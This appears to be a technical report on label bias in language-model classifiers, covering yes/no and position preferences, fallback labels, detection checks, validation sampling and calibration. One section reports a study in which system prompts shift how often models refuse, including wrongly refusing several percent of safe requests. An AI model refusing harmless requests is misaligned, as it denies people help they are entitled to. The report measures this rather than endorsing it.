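Other models lean towards "Yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 short English reasoning problems. A typical problem states that someone will probably be at a party. If it then asks whether he might be there, the correct answer is "Yes"; if it asks whether he is certain to be there, the correct answer is "No". The paper measures the preference as a model's accuracy on questions where "Yes" is correct minus its accuracy on questions where "No" is correct. A model that always answers "Yes" scores +1, and one that always answers "No" scores −1.

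The scores ranged from −0.66 for the smallest Gemma 4 model to +0.84 for the smallest Qwen 3 model. The sign also varied within the Qwen 3 family, whose six models, from smallest to largest, scored +0.84, +0.53, −0.57, +0.28, −0.39 and −0.17. Only nine of the 29 models were right more than half the time both when the correct answer was "Yes" and when it was "No".

Some of the most extreme scores came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored +0.82, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored +0.73. But Hasan and colleagues had turned off the written reasoning, so the models answered immediately, and their scores may not hold for normal use. Claude Opus 4.7 (−0.25) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (+0.10) had milder preferences, in opposite directions.

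### What "yes" means after a negative question

Hasan and colleagues also compared two wordings of the same negative question, "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?". Each model answered 2,400 matched pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "Yes" to 10% of the "incorrect" questions and 66% of the "not correct" questions. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 21%.

Random guessing would give about 50%, so an accuracy of 21% means the model was fairly reliably answering a different question. Reversing its answers to the "not correct" questions gives an accuracy of 79%, almost the same as before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the same pattern, with accuracies of 78.5% for "incorrect", 17.5% for "not correct" and 82.5% after reversal. In everyday English, "Is it not correct that he might come?" usually invites the listener to confirm that he might. The models probably read the questions that way,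 but the scoring was based on the literal meaning of "not".

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, tested this explanation directly. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, about as many as 105 short moral stories in six languages. They asked about each story in opposite wordings, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?", and defined the yes/no preference as

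b = ½ × (share judging the act wrong when asked "wrong?" − share judging it wrong when asked "right?")

The value of b is zero if a model's judgment doesn't depend on the wording and negative if the model favours "no". With plain questions, b was negative in all 48 combinations of model and language and averaged −0.11. This means the share of replies that condemned an act was on average 22 percentage points lower when the question asked whether the act was wrong than when it asked whether the act was right.

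The researchers then asked negative questions, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", and counted "yes" as agreement that the act was wrong. The sign of b changed in 19 of the 48 combinations, which at face value means that negating the question reversed the models' preference.

The replies were full sentences that began with "yes" or "no", so Huang and colleagues also had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the judgment from the whole sentence. The first word conflicted with this reading in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions. In a sample of the conflicts after negative questions, three stronger judge configurations agreed with the whole-sentence reading 93 to 96% of the time.

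The judgments in the sentences also matched those the models gave when they could answer freely, with a typical correlation of 0.94 across the stories. The correlation between the first word and its own sentence was only 0.67. The models' judgments had mostly stayed the same, but the meaning of "yes" had changed. In English, "yes" endorsed the view named in the question 99% of the time after "Don't you think...?" but only 22% of the time after questions such as "Do you not agree...?"

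The change of sign in the 19 combinations is therefore mainly a fault in how the answers are read, but the consequences for an operator can be just as bad. If a crisis service asks "Is this person not in danger?" and its program reads only the first word of the reply, the program may file people in danger as safe even though the model detected the danger.

### Yes or no against a rating scale

An operator can ask a model for a number instead of a yes or no. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) compared the two formats on five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The models played survey respondents with given ages, incomes and political views. In one experiment, they judged 210 statements about values, such as whether abortion should be legal, by answering "Yes" or "No" in one format and giving a rating from 0 to 10 in the other. The researchers counted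 ratings above the midpoint as support and randomly assigned ratings at the midpoint to support or opposition.

The models supported 74.5% of the statements when they answered on the scale, but only 60.7% when they answered "Yes" or "No". Support was also lower when they answered with digits, at 65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did, so the words themselves were not the main reason for the drop.

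We cannot judge from these figures which format is better, because there is no correct answer to whether a simulated voter supports a policy. In the second experiment, which used 213 news headlines that people had already rated, question wording mattered more than format.

| How the model answered | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Scale from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| Letters K and L, with their meanings swapped in half the trials | 24.6% |
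| "Is this headline positive?", yes or no | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?", yes or no | 59.3% |

The models answered "No" 68% of the time, averaged over the two yes-or-no questions. If they had judged each headline the same way under both questions, the figure would have been 50%. A 68% rate is a yes/no preference of about −0.18 in the units that Huang and colleagues use.

The models' scale ratings had no consistent leaning compared with the human ratings, but their two-way answers leaned towards "negative". The 95% interval for that leaning, from −1.74 to −0.02, only just excludes zero, so the evidence for it is fairly weak.

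Part of the preference for "No" may come from the ordinary meaning of the questions rather than from label bias. A dull headline is neither positive nor negative, so "No" is a natural answer both to whether it is positive and to whether it is negative. The prompt told the models that "No" meant "positive" when the question named "negative", but they may still have answered the question in its ordinary sense. The same could apply to moral stories, because an act can be neither right nor wrong. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found a stronger preference for "no" on stories about acceptable acts than on stories about clear violations. This explanation fits Braun's results less well, because a contract clause that is not valid is void.

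The wording of a question can change how many messages a crisis service labels "urgent" rather than "routine". If many messages fall between the two, asking "Is this urgent?" will produce fewer urgent labels than asking "Is this routine?" and treating every "No" as urgent. A rating scale provides intermediate options for these messages, but someone still has to decide which rating is high enough for action.

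### Letters, positions and repeated words

In a multiple-choice prompt, a model may favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is an early reference for these effects, and Huang and colleagues cite it as evidence that option order and labels can change a model's answers.

A preference for a label is easy to confuse with a preference for a position because "A" and "1" usually come first. Bhatt and Ivanova's models favoured answer "1", which may reflect a preference for the digit, the first position or both. To separate the two preferences, an experimenter has to vary the labels and their order independently.

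Huang and colleagues measured how answer position affects newer models. They attached each letter to a full statement, for example "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did", and presented the statements in both orders. On average, the models chose the second statement 55% of the time. The preference was larger for Mistral Medium 3.5 (62%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (61%) and almost absent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (51%). It barely changed when the question became negative, so it seems to be more stable than the preference for "yes" or "no".

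The models also favoured statements that repeated a word from the question. For example, when asked whether they opposed Elsa's act, they were more likely to choose the statement containing "oppose". They chose such statements 58% of the time on average, and Mistral Medium 3.5 did so 70% of the time. The effect almost disappeared under negative questions.

A common precaution is to run each question twice with the options in opposite orders and average the results. This removes a preference for a position, but the repeated word is in the question both times and still biases the model toward the same statement. To cancel both effects, an operator needs to run each wording in both orders, which takes four runs per text.

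These effects are small compared with those of "not correct", and they matter most in close cases. A shift from 50% to 55% would mislabel few clear emergencies, but it could decide the label in many borderline cases. Making a model answer with a single letter can also affect medical triage.

### Fallback labels

Many label sets include an option for unclear cases, such as "other", "neutral" or "no information". Without this option, a model has to assign every text to a category, even one that may not fit. But a model can also use the option for difficult cases, which often include the ones the operator is looking for.

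*MultiSoc-4D* studies this on more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok each received a file of comments and a document with the labelling rules, and labelled every comment for topic, sentiment, hate and sarcasm. To check the models' labels, human annotators labelled 500 of the comments under the same rules. The table gives the number of comments that received each label.

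| Label | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 46 |
| Sarcastic | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 35 |
| Neutral sentiment | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 | 316 |
| "Other" topic | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 | 291 |

In the error analysis, the models missed an average of 36.75 of the 46 hateful comments, or 80%, and 75% of the 35 sarcastic ones. The gap is slightly smaller when counting labels, because the models used "hateful" 14 times on average, 30% as often as the humans did. The paper's text gives this ratio as one fifth, but that figure appears to be the share of hateful comments that the models found.

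These results are based on 46 hateful comments. For a single model that found nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed runs from about 67% to 89%. The models clearly missed most of the comments, but the exact share could easily differ in another sample.

Sensitivity and specificity show that the models had some ability to recognise hate but used the label only for the clearest cases. If they found about 9 of the 46 hateful comments and wrongly flagged about 5 of the other 454, their d' was roughly 1.5 and their criterion +1.6. A program that never used the label would still be right on 91% of the comments.

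The researchers call the problem "instruction-induced label collapse". The rules required annotators to choose "Other", "Neutral" and "No" when a comment was unclear, and the models' prompt added the line "Prioritize neutral labeling where appropriate". There is therefore good reason to suspect that the models were simply following the prompt.

However, the experiment has no condition without these instructions, so it cannot show how much of the problem they caused. Claude's labels suggest that the instructions were not the whole cause. Claude had the same prompt as the other models but used "Neutral" and "Other" much less often than the humans did, and it labelled 231 comments negative, compared with the humans' 90. Models given the same instructions leaned in opposite directions, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that the instructions override the differences between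 models.

A fairer test would run each model on the same comments with and without the default rule, and with and without a separate "unsure" label. If most of the comments labelled "unsure" were labelled "No" when that option was missing, the operator would know that many of the "No" labels had been guesses.

### Standing instructions

The instruction to prefer neutral labels was part of the task prompt. An operator can also put such an instruction in the system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the system prompt shifts a model's criterion for refusing requests more than its sensitivity (d').

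The models in this experiment responded to requests rather than labelling texts. Llama 3.1-8B sorted each response into one of six types without seeing the request. Only a plain refusal counted as the positive label, so if a model answered a dangerous request with a clarifying question or a safe alternative, that counted as a miss.

The eight families of system prompt each put a different priority first, such as answering, refusing, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of detail, with three wordings per level, for a total of 72 prompts. Ten open models responded to the same 850 requests under every prompt, and 600 of those requests were unsafe.

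The researchers compared the effects using partial eta squared, the share of variation that one factor explains after excluding variation due to the other factors.

| Factor | Effect on the criterion | Effect on d' |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.942 | 0.914 |
| Family of system prompt | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Level of detail | 0.188 | 0.014 |

As the prompts became more detailed, the average criterion fell from 0.51 to 0.44 and then to 0.36. Across the same prompts, d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

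These changes are moderate in practice. For a model with a d' of 2.4, switching from refuse-first to answer-first prompts raises the criterion from 0.30 to 0.55. The model then refuses 74% of unsafe requests instead of 82%, and wrongly refuses about 4% of safe ones instead of 7%.

The most detailed prompts also included instructions for cases of doubt. The paper's main text gives refusing by default as an example, but the refuse-first prompts in its appendix contain an instruction to ask a question when unsure and a warning against refusing harmless tasks. These instructions make the fall in the criterion more surprising, and they are a reason to measure an instruction's effect instead of assuming the model will follow it as written.

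It is unclear how well these results carry over to classification. A model that refuses a request may have recognised the danger or may just tend to refuse, and the researchers say they did not measure recognition directly. Their check of the automatic sorting was also limited. A human rater agreed with it on 72 of 105 responses from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Still, telling a classifier in its system prompt to put safety first could plausibly have the same effect.

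### Does the preference belong to the model?

If a model favours "no" under one wording and "yes" under another, it may seem wrong to attribute either preference to the model itself. Whether that attribution is right affects how people should test the model.

If the preference is a property of the model, its developer could measure it once on a standard set of questions and publish the result, and every user could correct for it. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results give this view some support, since the choice of model explained far more of the variation in the criterion than the choice of prompt did. A model that refused readily under one system prompt tended to do so under the others. In Huang and colleagues' study, the preference for the second option also depended more on the model than on the language.

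The preference for "yes" or "no" seems to depend on the model and the prompt together, so a figure published for one prompt is a poor guide to the preference under another. In Huang and colleagues' data for plain questions, particular combinations of model and language accounted for 56% of the variation in the size of the preference, beyond what the model or the language explained alone. A tester who had measured Claude Opus 4.7 only on questions with "incorrect" could not have predicted how often it would answer "Yes" to questions with "not correct".

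Someone choosing between models can use a standard test to learn which ones generally flag more cases, especially if the test averages over several wordings. But estimating how many emergencies a working system will miss requires testing the exact prompt, answer options and rule for reading answers that the system uses, and testing again after any of them changes.

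## How label bias is detected

To find out how many emergencies a system misses, an operator has to compare its labels with those of human experts. Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, so it makes sense to start with checks that don't need them. These checks can reveal a strong bias toward one label, but a model can pass all of them and still mislabel many texts.

### Checks without reference labels

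The simplest check, as in the GPT-3 experiment with film reviews, is to give the model a text with no content and look at the label probabilities. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* reports that "N/A", the common choice for this text, is not neutral. When the researchers used it to correct GPT-J on sentiment tasks, the model became biased towards "positive", presumably because it had been treating "N/A" as slightly negative. They recommend building a string of average text length from random words in the unlabelled texts, repeating this 20 times and averaging the label probabilities.

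Testing a model on meaningless input such as "N/A" measures its label bias on that input, which may differ from its bias on real messages. Reif and Schwartz suspect that the difference is larger for instruction-tuned models, because such input is rare in those models' training data. In their tests, a correction based on "N/A" made these models' labels more biased.

An operator can also reorder the options, or swap the letters attached to them, and see whether the answers change. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) proposes a measure that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. It is the variance in the probability the model assigns to each option's content across all possible orders, and it is zero if the order makes no difference.

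A model's preference for particular letters can be hard to detect on easy questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows that the overall unevenness in a model's letter choices equals its flip rate multiplied by its skew. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes when the answer options are reordered, and the skew is how unevenly it picks the letters on those questions. With a skew of 0.3, the overall unevenness is 0.03 on a test where 10% of answers flip, but 0.15 on a harder test where half do. Across 41 model versions and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate mostly followed accuracy and uncertainty, while the skew followed the model's preference for particular letters.

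Reordering only reveals a preference for a position or a letter. A model that favours "routine" wherever it stands in the list will pass.

Asking a model a question and its opposite, as in the study of moral stories, can reveal a preference for one answer word. If the model answers "yes" to both "Is this urgent?" and "Is this routine?", at least one answer is wrong.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 settings on 20 moral dilemmas. Each model said whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards "no", where 1 is the maximum. Huang also reversed the printed order of the answers, and could then attribute 0.70 of the bias to the word "no" and 0.21 to its position.

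GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no pull (0.08) on the same questions. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varied both their meaning and their order. Here the model showed a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative verdict, the largest in the study. Answering "yes" to a yes-or-no question means both choosing a word and agreeing, so a pull towards agreeing could cancel out a pull towards the word "no".

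Paired questions also reveal little if the model leans strongly one way on every test item. In Huang's equations, the probability of a given judgment is σ((θ + m)/s) under one wording and σ((θ − m)/s) under the other. θ is the model's leaning, m is the pull of the wording, s is how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, a model with no leaning (θ = 0) gives the judgment 88% of the time under one wording and 12% under the other. With θ = 0.8, it does so more than 99% of the time under both. The pull is equally strong in both cases but barely changes the answers in the second, so a fair test needs some borderline texts.

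*The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) describes a check for models that apply the wrong definition of a label, a problem none of the checks above would expose. The researchers asked nine models to explain concepts such as toxicity in their own words and compared the answers with the official definitions of five datasets. Models tended to label a dataset better when their own definition was close to the official one. They stayed about as confident when deliberately given a definition that didn't fit the task, so their confidence did not help to detect the problem.

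Finally, an operator can compare the share of texts the model flags with an outside estimate of prevalence. If a crisis service knows from past years that 4% of its messages are emergencies and the model flags 12%, the model is probably flagging too many, unless the messages have changed. If π is the prevalence, then

share flagged = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

The share of items that the model labels positive equals the true share, π, whenever missed cases and false alarms are equal in number, whether there are 5 of each or 500. So although a difference between the two shares is evidence of label bias, many labels can still be wrong when the shares match.

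The operator should also leave the expected prevalence out of the prompt, because stating it can change the share of texts the model flags as positive. Raising the stated share of positive texts from 50% to 80% should add log 4, or about 1.39, to the log-odds of a positive label. *Represented but misread* found that the log-odds shifted by less than the stated change justified in raw models, and by more in most models with further training.

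### Measures that need reference labels

Once experts have labelled a sample, the most useful figures are the model's error rates for each true class. These show the direction and size of its bias, and can be used to calculate d' (sensitivity) and c (response bias).

If the model also rates its confidence, an operator can check whether low sensitivity comes from a strict threshold or from poor discrimination. In a pilot for *Represented but misread*, models judged whether German chat messages came from a human or an AI. Claude Opus 4.6 applied the label "AI" to at most 14% of the messages it had written itself. In its confidence ratings, however, it rated an AI message as more AI-like than a human one 69 to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, when guessing would give 50%. Much of its low sensitivity therefore came from a strict threshold. GPT-5.4-mini ranked the AI message higher only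 20 to 34% of the time, so it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like, which moving the threshold can't fix.

Dong and colleagues point out that the criterion, c, measures the threshold relative to the examples in one benchmark, so values from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. For example, a c of +0.4 on a set of blatant threats doesn't mean the same as +0.4 on a set of veiled ones.

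Reif and Schwartz use two measures that work for any number of labels. BiasScore concerns the probabilities. It averages the model's label probabilities within each true class, averages those results across the classes, and measures the distance from an even split:

BiasScore = ½ Σ | p̄(y) − 1/K |

Here p̄(y) is the balanced average probability of label y, and K is the number of labels.

RSD, the relative standard deviation of class accuracies, concerns the labels themselves:

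RSD = √( (1/K) Σ (accᵢ − acc)² ) / acc

Here accᵢ is the accuracy on class i and acc is the accuracy on all texts.

Suppose a model reads ten messages and gives "Yes, dangerous" these probabilities:

| True class | Probability of "Yes" for each message | Average | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (4) | 0.90, 0.60, 0.40, 0.26 | 0.54 | 2 of 4 |
| Harmless (6) | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.30 | 6 of 6 |

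The balanced average for "Yes" is (0.54 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.42, which leaves 0.58 for "No". BiasScore is ½ × (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08. A plain average over the ten messages would give 0.396 for "Yes" and a score of about 0.10, but part of that score would come from the larger number of harmless messages.

For RSD, the class accuracies are 0.5 and 1.0, and the overall accuracy is 0.8. The squared differences from the overall accuracy are 0.09 and 0.04. Their mean is 0.065, and the square root of that is about 0.255. Dividing by 0.8 gives an RSD of about 0.32.

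RSD gives the size of an imbalance but not its direction. Models A and B, which have opposite leanings, both have an RSD of 0.125. RSD can also be above zero when there is no label bias. For example, with three equally common classes, a model might always be right on the first but confuse the other two with each other half the time. It would give each label exactly as often as it should, but its RSD would be 0.35.

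*Hearing the Order* (2025) warns that RSD, the relative standard deviation of accuracy across classes, may capture bias poorly when the classes are unequal in size. If one message in 100 is dangerous, a model that labels everything "No" has an RSD of about 0.7, while a model that labels everything "Yes" has an RSD of about 70, even though both ignore the text. For a task like this, the error rates for each class are much easier to interpret.

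### Measurements across many tasks

Reif and Schwartz were the first to measure label bias on a large scale. They tested ten models, five base and five instruction-tuned, on 279 English classification and multiple-choice tasks. The models came from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families and had 7 to 40 billion parameters. For most tasks, they used up to 1,000 texts for testing and set aside another 32 to compute BiasScore.

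Every model had an average RSD of 0.6 or more when the prompt contained two solved examples or none, and the raw models were around 0.9. On a balanced two-label task, an RSD of 0.6 could mean an accuracy of 96% on one class and 24% on the other. With eight examples, RSD fell to about 0.4, which could mean accuracies of 91% and 39%, and adding more examples helped little. Some of this may be confusion between similar classes, but 197 of the 279 tasks had only two labels, where that explanation doesn't apply.

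The choice of examples greatly affected label bias. Reif and Schwartz gave the raw Llama 2-7B five sets of eight examples for each task. Its average RSD was 0.35 with the least biased set for each task and 1.10 with the most biased. The mix of labels mattered less than the GPT-3 experiments suggested. On the two-label tasks, an uneven mix had little effect until more than three quarters of the examples had the same label.

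Larger models and instruction-tuned models had a lower RSD but often a higher BiasScore, which can happen because BiasScore depends on how extreme the probabilities are. Model A from the first section catches 90% of dangerous messages and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones. If it always gives its chosen label a probability of 60%, its balanced average for "Yes" is 0.52 and its BiasScore is 0.02. If it always gives its chosen label 99%, the average is about 0.60 and the BiasScore is about 0.10, but the labels and the RSD are the same. Training that makes a model more confident can therefore raise its BiasScore even while its labels improve.

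A low BiasScore can also be misleading. When Reif and Schwartz picked the set of examples with the lowest BiasScore for each task, the average RSD was 0.76, slightly worse than the average of 0.69 across all sets. An operator choosing a prompt should therefore judge it by the errors in its labels, and use the probabilities mainly to understand where those errors come from.

In 2026, Bhatt and Ivanova measured label bias in newer models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Falcon 3, which are now a generation or more old. They added up the absolute differences between each label's true share and the share the model gave it, then halved the total. On a balanced two-label test, 0 means an even split and 0.5 means the model always gives the same label. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.1-8B when given two solved examples.

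| Test (number of labels) | Raw model: bias | Raw model: accuracy | Tuned model: bias | Tuned model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, bAbI (2) | 0.410 | 59.0% | 0.131 | 86.6% |
| Everyday knowledge, EWoK (2) | 0.305 | 65.9% | 0.122 | 75.0% |
| Properties of things, COMPS (2) | 0.185 | 79.0% | 0.036 | 86.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, SNLI (3) | 0.333 | 49.0% | 0.305 | 53.4% |
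| Science exam questions, MMLU (4) | 0.146 | 52.1% | 0.068 | 56.5% |

A bias of 0.410 means the raw model gave one of its two answers to 91% of the reading questions. Tuning reduced this to 63%, but it hardly helped on SNLI. The bias also changed with the prompt. When Bhatt and Ivanova estimated an adjustment under one prompt and applied it to a different prompt, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 65 of 624 cases.

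The best evidence on more recent systems is Huang's study, which found at least one measurable preference in each of the 23 settings. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning showed only small preferences. But the study used moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answers, so these preferences can't be converted into error rates.

### A correct total from wrong labels

Bhatt and Ivanova's measure compares totals, so it is zero whenever the errors cancel out. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found a real model where this happened. He tested three open models with 7 billion parameters on 500 tweets, of which the reference labels marked 215 (43.0%) as hateful. The counts below are calculated from his error rates.

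| Model | Hateful tweets missed, of 215 | Other tweets wrongly flagged, of 285 | Share labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 68 (31.6%) | 68 (23.9%) | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 11 (5.1%) | 172 (60.4%) | 75.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 (6.5%) | 152 (53.3%) | 70.6% |

Zephyr's estimate of the prevalence was exactly right, although it mislabelled 136 of the 500 tweets. A researcher who only wanted the total for this set would have got the right number by luck, but a moderator who acted on the labels would have left up 68 hateful tweets and removed 68 acceptable ones. The estimate would also be wrong on a set with a different prevalence. If only 10% of the tweets were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, Zephyr would label about 28% hateful.

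By this report's definition, Zephyr has almost no label bias on this set, with a criterion of about +0.1. Its main fault is poor discriminability, with a d' of about 1.2. Mistral and Qwen separate the tweets slightly better, both with a d' of 1.4, but have criteria of about −0.9 and −0.8. Adjusting their thresholds could remove many of their false alarms, though they would also miss more hateful tweets.

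Zephyr's results were very different on offensive language, where it missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others, which gives a criterion of about +1.2. Kotte describes Mistral and Qwen as over-applying harmful labels in general, but on this task they missed 31.2% and 26.3% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 16.5% and 18.1% of the others. Their criteria are slightly positive, so their strong over-flagging was specific to hate speech.

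On 280 tweets about abortion, all three models used the "against" label too rarely and the "no stance" label too often. In the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets were against abortion, compared with 27.9% in Zephyr's labels and 43.9% in those of the other two models.

Kotte compared a neutral prompt with three others, which described the model as committed to safety and fairness, described it as a mechanical labelling function, or asked it to reason briefly before answering. None of the four prompts corrected all the models. Brief reasoning raised Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 53.9%, the best result on that task, but lowered Qwen's to 40.7%. The safety prompt lowered Mistral's estimate to 37.1%. On hate speech, Mistral's and Qwen's estimates stayed at 65% or higher under every prompt.

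In Zephyr's hate-speech results, a researcher who compared prompts only by their estimates of prevalence would have rejected the better one. With brief reasoning, the share of hateful tweets Zephyr missed fell from 31.6% to 20.2%, but its estimate of their prevalence rose from 43.0% to 47.0%. These figures imply that the prompt with reasoning produced about 43 missed tweets and 63 false alarms, fewer of each than the prompt without it.

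These are small models on old tweets, and larger ones may make fewer errors.

### Planning a validation sample

The sample should be a random selection of the texts the system will handle, and it should not be used to build the system. Tai and Li, for example, revised their codebooks using one sample and tested the revisions on another, with about 100 texts per class where the data allowed. If an operator rewrites a prompt until it works on one set of messages, the error rates on that set will be too low.

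Sensitivity depends only on the positive cases, so their number determines how precise the estimate is. For different numbers of positives, the table gives the 95% confidence interval when the model catches 80% of them, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. It also gives the number of random texts needed to find that many positives when 2% of texts are positive.

| Positives in the sample | Caught | 95% interval for sensitivity | Random texts needed |
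|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | 2,500 |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% | 10,000 |

With 20 positives, the system might be missing anywhere from one emergency in twelve to more than two in five. Even with 200, the interval is 11 points wide. Anglin gives similar figures for planning. A 90% interval that extends no more than 5 points either side of the estimate requires 99 positives if the true sensitivity is 90%, and 170 if it is 80%.

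Smaller samples can still reveal a large bias. Kotte recommends 50 to 100 labelled texts, drawn separately from each class. With 50 non-hateful tweets, Mistral's false alarm rate of 60% would have a confidence interval of about 46 to 72%, which is enough to reject the model. It takes far more texts to show that a model is safe, because even if experts find no errors in 100 texts, the true error rate could be nearly 4%.

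When positives are rare, a random sample wastes most of the experts' time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a 100-item sample with about two clear defects. It recommends including more of the rare class. This distorts precision, which depends on how common positives are, but not sensitivity or specificity, because each is calculated within one class. The added positives must resemble real ones, since a set of obvious emergencies would make any model look sensitive.

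Label bias is hard to detect because nobody knows in advance which texts are positive. A common solution is to sample separately from the texts the model flagged and those it didn't. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) stresses that checking only the flagged texts is not enough, because all the positives the model missed are among the unflagged texts.

The results then have to be weighted to represent the full set. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 messages. Experts check 100 flagged messages and find 80 dangerous ones, then check 100 unflagged messages and find 2. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 80 / 82, or 98%. But the 80 represent 800 dangerous messages (80% of 1,000), and the 2 represent 180 (2% of 9,000). The weighted estimate is 800 / 980, or 82%.

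This estimate is also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the share of dangerous messages among the unflagged ones runs from about 0.6% to 7%, or about 50 to 630 missed messages. Even if we treat the 800 as exact, the sensitivity could be from 56% to 94%. In a case like this, most additional expert time should go to unflagged messages, especially those the model came close to flagging.

Mistakes by human readers are multiplied by the same sampling weights. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which checks a model that searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, notes that if only fifteen reports were sampled from one large group, each would represent more than 300 reports. One mistake by the human reader could then account for most of the estimated false alarm rate.

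Sampling flagged and unflagged transcripts separately doesn't always produce enough positives. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed to review 25 of each for every benchmark but still struggled to reach its target of 100 confirmed violations, and its sensitivity estimates had wide intervals.

### Disputed reference labels

All of these calculations treat the expert labels as correct. When positives are rare, even a few wrong labels can greatly distort the results. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are truly dangerous, and the experts find all 20 but also mark 10 harmless ones as dangerous. They are wrong about only 1% of the messages, but a perfect model would appear to miss 10 of the 30 messages they marked as dangerous.

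On some tasks, experts disagree with each other as much as with the model. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On one of its labels, the kappa was 0.52 between the model and an expert, and 0.54 between two experts. The model's apparent errors on that label may be due as much to the label as to the model. Measured agreement also depends on which people the model is compared with, so *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares LLM judges with each group of annotators separately.

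Rechecking only the texts on which the model and the expert annotators disagree can raise the model's measured accuracy but not lower it, because texts that both got wrong are never rechecked. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 such passages about the minimum wage and concluded that annotators had caused a significant portion of the supposed model errors. A fairer review would also include a random sample of the texts on which the model and the annotators agreed, and the reviewers wouldn't know which label came from the model.

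Some texts will remain disputed after careful review, so an operator can calculate the error rates twice, counting the disputed texts first as negative and then as positive. Suppose experts agree that 40 messages are dangerous and disagree about another 20, and the model flags 36 of the first group and 5 of the second. Its sensitivity is 90% if the disputed messages are harmless and 68% if they are dangerous. Collecting more messages of the same kind wouldn't close that gap, because it comes from disagreement about what counts as dangerous.

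## Adjusting the model's scores and labels

An operator who finds label bias can often reduce it without changing the model. If the bias is a constant shift in the log-odds, the b in the equation above, the operator only has to estimate b and subtract it. Calibration methods do this, and they differ mainly in the texts they use to estimate b. Zhao and colleagues compare this to zeroing a set of scales before weighing something. "Calibration" also commonly means matching a model's confidence to its accuracy, which is a separate procedure.

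### Correcting with an empty text

Zhao and colleagues introduced contextual calibration. The operator first runs the usual prompt, including its instructions and solved examples, with an empty text and records the probability of each label. Suppose the model gives "Yes" 0.7 and "No" 0.3. For each real case, the operator then divides each label's probability by the one recorded for the empty text. A message with 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.4 for "No" gets 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33. Dividing both results by their sum, 2.19, makes them add up to 1 and gives about 0.39 for "Yes" and 0.61 for "No", so the label changes from "Yes" to "No".

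With two labels, this is the same as raising the cut-off for "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.7. The model gives "Yes" a higher probability when there is no message than the 0.6 it gives for this one, so the 0.6 isn't even weak evidence of danger.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three inputs: "N/A", a marker for a masked word, and an empty string. The correction needs only a few extra queries per prompt. It raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points and made accuracy vary less between prompts.

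### Other ways to estimate the preference

Contextual calibration fails if the model treats the empty text as meaningful or has a preference that appears only with real words. On three tweet tasks without solved examples, it lowered GPT-J's average macro-F1 from 56.0 to 30.9, while domain-context calibration, proposed in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, raised it to 65.9. Domain-context calibration estimates the preference from the random-word strings described earlier. Replacing "N/A", matching typical text length and taking the words from the task each contributed to the gain.

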